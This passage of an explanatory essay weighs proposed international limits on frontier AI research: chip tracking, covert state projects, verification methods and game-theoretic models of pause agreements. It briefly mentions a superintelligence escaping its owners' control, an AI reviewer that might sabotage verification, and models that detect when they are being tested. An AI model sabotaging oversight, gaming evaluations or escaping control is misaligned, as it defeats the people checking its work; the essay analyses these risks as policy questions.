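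The inference floor is the most attractive rule for ordinary users. In the example, the computing power available to customers would rise from 50 units to 70, or to 100 under a full floor, so people would probably pay less or wait less. They would be worse off later, because new models would arrive more slowly or not at all. The age limit would hardly affect them at first, and it would let them use each new model before the company's own researchers could.

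The treaty draft would burden people more. They could keep today's chatbots and get better specialised tools, but they would go without improvements to general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. Anyone with more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored data centre, but could still own them and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues accept that industry and investors would also lose money.

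The AI Futures Project is confident that strong limits should start around when the Automated Coder arrives, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030, but its members disagree about starting now. It would begin by trying out a safety minimum of 5% to 20%. One reader objected that no existing American law clearly allows any of this, and that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Both are probably right about different situations, so a government that waits for an emergency may get a rule quickly but not a carefully designed one.

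Limits on chips would do the most to strengthen a training halt. In the example, adding a 70% inference floor to a halt cuts the chips available for experiments from 50 units to 30, and requiring 25 of those to go to published safety research leaves 5. But a floor applies only to the companies it names, whereas Article VIII would also apply to universities, rich amateurs and anyone with a new idea and 16 chips at home.

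## Whether limits on research can be verified

A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for months, in data centres that satellites can see. Research is much harder to detect. About half of the innovations behind two leading open models took no more than eight H100s to develop, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Running a finished model is even harder to detect. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it.

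While people do the research, a secret project needs experts as well as chips. Few people have the skills to push frontier AI forward, so a government that recruited many of the best would have trouble keeping it quiet. Once AI can do the research, the project needs chips and the weights of a good enough model, but hardly any experts. Inspectors can't count copies of a model as they count chips, because the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and developers make many copies during normal training. Barnett points out that even a country that had deleted a model couldn't prove it.

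### Counting the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that governments could track new chips from the few factories that make them, and could monitor the chips in declared data centres or, in the worst case, cut off their power. Finding undeclared chips is much harder. Satellites can reliably identify a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but smaller ones look increasingly like other commercial buildings.

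At the speed assumed in the treaty draft, 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. If the rough guess about testing is right, that is enough compute to show that a new method would work in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A search for buildings would probably find a site built for frontier training but could miss one large enough for serious research.

Estimates of how many chips governments could locate differ. Analysts working from public information have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that a fuller search would leave about a million, or 5%, unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5%, leaving 1.5% unaccounted for, as Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten. The estimates differ partly because the project assumes governments can use chip companies'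 customer records and send inspectors.

Smuggling makes the higher figure harder to believe. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. China's government may know where these chips are and could declare them under an agreement, but the United States would have no reliable sales records to check the declaration against.

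Those chips will become a smaller share of the total as the world buys more. In the AI Futures Project's scenario for the start of 2029, they would be about 0.3% of 200 million. But the covert project it imagines has 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in just over two days if they could all work on one run. Locating 98.5% of chips may therefore be enough to show that a rival is far behind the legal frontier, but not that nobody is training a forbidden model.

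### What a covert project could achieve

In the project's forecast, a covert project that starts around 2030 would take more than ten years to reach superintelligence. This baffled one reader of *AI 2040*, because the same forecast puts superintelligence in 2031 if the race continues, only about a year after the covert project would start.

The project answers that chips drive progress, and that legal research would have about 200 times as many as the covert team. The equation from the analysis of a 90% cut in chips gives this some support, though a 200-fold difference is far outside its intended range. It implies that the covert team would advance roughly 40 to 70 times more slowly than legal developers who didn't restrain themselves. A year of those developers' work would then take the covert team decades, so the project's forecast already allows for the team learning a good deal from other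 people's research.

Another reader disputed the assumption about chips. By one common estimate, a human brain does about as much computation as a single H100, so half a million hidden chips would be more than enough to run superintelligence if somebody found an algorithm as efficient as the brain. Byrnes makes the same argument. The forecast can't rule out such an algorithm, because it extrapolates from methods that improve with more computing power.

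Another participant in the discussion doubted that a secret breakthrough would be decisive. They argued that unless the AI could invent weapons that need almost no industry, its owners would have to build robots, factories and drones, which other countries would notice and could attack. This is probably right about slow routes to power, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who expects a superintelligence to escape its owners' control.

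The start date matters more to the project than any of this. One member thinks the prospects look very good if an agreement begins a year before the Automated Coder, and better still if it begins much earlier. A covert project is much more worrying if the agreement begins at that milestone or later, because the covert project would start with a model that can already do research. The project's members disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan, and they remain very uncertain.

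### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher has compiled the most complete list of ways to verify a ban on research itself. He sorted 28 of them into four groups by what they target and ranked them within each group by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
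| Organisations that declare themselves | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance review of research plans |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of inference, a list of approved models |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of AI that can do AI research, guarding existing algorithms and data |

The last group prevents violations rather than detecting them. Scher includes it because a government could still be more confident in a rival that had taken these steps.

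He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would be the most effective ways to find a secret project. An agreement could copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. It could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring, chip rentals and communications. Nuclear arms treaties from SALT I to New START let each side monitor the other by its own means and forbade interference with that monitoring.

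Both methods would probably work less well against automated research. A project that relies mostly on copies of a model has fewer employees who might have second thoughts, and fewer specialists whose disappearance from public life somebody might notice. It would still need electricity, engineers to run the data centre and officials to approve the money.

For companies that have declared themselves, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read all the code, experiment logs and research documents at a company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek and flag anything that looked like forbidden research. It could tell inspectors only that a piece of code broke a rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also says checks should be confidential, as well as trusted and visible, because it is hard to ask rivals to share secrets. Inspectors would also need evidence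 that the review happened each time, and that the AI reviewer was competent and not sabotaging the process.

Inference monitoring applies the same idea to the use of models. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, would read the requests people and agents make, the model's use of tools and its answers. Many companies already screen for forbidden uses this way, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the screening covers everything would be much harder. Because a few chips are enough to run a model, monitoring gives high confidence only if it covers almost every relevant cluster.

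Reviewing training runs is easier for inspectors because they don't have to detect new ideas. They check that the code for large runs in monitored data centres uses only familiar methods, or new ones irrelevant to frontier AI. A small team might find a better algorithm on hidden chips, but it would need many more to show that the algorithm works at scale and to train a strong model with it. This is probably the most useful of the five checks, since it catches research at its most expensive stage, when there are the fewest places to inspect. But it can't detect a covert project with enough chips of its own.

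Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the declared methods and computing power don't explain. Such a test can raise suspicion but can't prove a violation, because nobody can accurately predict how capable a model should be, and some models now detect when someone is testing them.

All of these checks depend on a definition of forbidden research, which Scher deliberately leaves open. If a rule banned all new training, inspectors would only have to tell training from inference. The treaty draft instead bans work that would significantly improve general-purpose AI, so a classifier would have to predict what an experiment might lead to. More mechanical rules would be easier to check. Scher's example is to allow no more than 5% computer code in a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. But such rules would also forbid some harmless models, and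 nobody can currently put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do.

Criminal penalties would leave inspectors fewer people to watch. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If the field had 30,000 people before the penalties, the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 would remain. The guess depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced, and it is more plausible for companies and academics than for governments. People working on a state's secret project would have little to fear from that state's own courts, so the remaining effort could be concentrated where inspectors have the least access.

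Governments could start whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work soon after an agreement, but most ways of checking what chips are doing still need a lot of research. Alexander thinks the technology for monitoring declared data centres could be ready in one to two years. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

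### An agreement with a clock

Even good monitoring may not be enough to sustain an agreement. Gan models two rival countries that pause together, with one starting six months behind the other. At first, the follower gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's methods. As the gap narrows, there is less to copy, so the follower would need 12 months, not six, to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

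During the pause, the gap stays the same but both countries' computing power doubles every six months. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and respond.

Gan then gives each country invented payoffs of 1 for an open race, 2.5 for keeping the agreement, and 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer. If the rival discovers the advance in time, the race resumes and the cheating country gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

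At the start, monitoring is good enough if it would detect cheating after 31 months on average. As the catch-up time shrinks, monitoring has to work faster and costs more. When the catch-up time reaches 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months in the main example, the necessary monitoring costs each country 1.5, everything it gains by cooperating. Changing one input at a time moves that date a great deal.

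| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't begin |

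For a 36-month pause, 31.8 months is also the latest point at which cheating can start for the model to apply, because anyone who started later would not catch up before the pause ended.

The model's dates are less reliable than its finding that extra chips shorten the time a cheating country would need to reach the frozen frontier. If governments also froze the number of chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months or more and, with the model's other inputs unchanged, the agreement could last for the whole pause. The model assumes that both countries stop improving their AI, but better algorithms would shorten the catch-up time just as extra chips do. Legal research during a halt could therefore weaken the agreement even if nobody used the results.

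Deterrence in this model also leaves a lot of danger, because a government that cheated despite a 32% chance of discovery would succeed about two times in three. That may be tolerable if success brings a temporary lead, but not if a single success could lead to catastrophe.

If a race is very dangerous, a government may not carry out its threat to resume it. In Gan's simulation, a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments believed that, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, but at the original monitoring cost the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. Countries that fear AI most may therefore need another punishment, such as destroying chips.

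### Acting before the checks stop working

Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including losing track of chips, the erosion of training limits, the arrival of dangerous models and the loss of political support. He calls five almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, a new and much more efficient kind of AI, and the development, release or escape of dangerous models. Governments could still reverse a refusal to accept inspectors or a failure to deter cheating.

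Research restrictions can fail, and the failure is difficult but not impossible to reverse. They can fail because researchers move to countries that won't cooperate, or because a state won't let inspectors into its military data centres. Refusing inspectors is a problem even if the state has no secret project, because its rivals can't know that.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build another that is directly dangerous, a threshold models would reach well before superintelligence. He judged that no existing model met this definition, but METR's later findings at Anthropic make that judgment harder to defend. If some models now meet it, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training from the start of a halt, including on clusters so small that inspectors might never find them.

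None of his recommendations for the present would stop research. Governments would register AI chips, require new ones to report their location, and keep chipmaking equipment within countries likely to accept inspections. They would also fund the development of monitoring technology and require companies to report their progress in automating research. The United States and China could tell each other where their large data centres are.

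He wants governments to act early because nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is. This is a good argument for inexpensive preparations, which would be useful under almost any later policy. It is a weaker argument for an immediate ban on research, because it applies equally well in any year and a ban has serious downsides.

### Surveillance and political abuse

Governments that care little about AI safety could use the same tools. Scher warns of political repression, the suppression of legitimate research, and leaks of sensitive information. He also thinks well-meaning officials could do damage by applying the rules badly. A whistleblower programme carries little of this risk, but his list also includes software that records what researchers do on their work computers, sealed workplaces without personal devices, undercover operations and lie detectors. The CIA tests all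 its staff with polygraphs, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, and a false alarm could end an innocent researcher's career.

As safeguards, some of the proposals would let an international judge accepted by the host country approve searches, and let a researcher's own government oversee interviews by foreign inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff, and gives its members the right to demand short-notice inspections that no member may refuse. Nobody has ever used that right, so its existence is little evidence of whether a great power would open a secret laboratory to its rival.

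These safeguards protect researchers from foreign governments better than from their own. A government that wanted to silence a scientist could accuse them of doing restricted research, and secrecy rules would make the accusation hard for outsiders to check. A vague ban makes this risk greater. Officials could invent a violation much more easily under a rule against anything that might significantly advance AI than under a rule against training above a certain number of FLOP.

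Automation would move some of the burden from people to machines, but the classifiers that look for forbidden research would also scan ordinary customers' chatbot conversations. Companies already do some of this screening. An agreement would make it an obligation to two or more governments, and a system that searches every conversation for AI research could search for political opinions with a small change to its instructions. Scher suggests that the systems protect privacy by default and pass a case to a human reviewer only when necessary. That would limit what officials see, but somebody would still have to control the list of things the system looks for, and the public would need a way to find out if the list changed.

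Alexander expects that once researchers could build a dangerous AI on university-scale hardware, rivals who don't trust each other would be unable to reach an agreement, and that stopping technology from getting to that point could take measures that look authoritarian. He sees this as a reason to finish alignment work before then, while supporters of a research ban see it as a reason to start the ban early.
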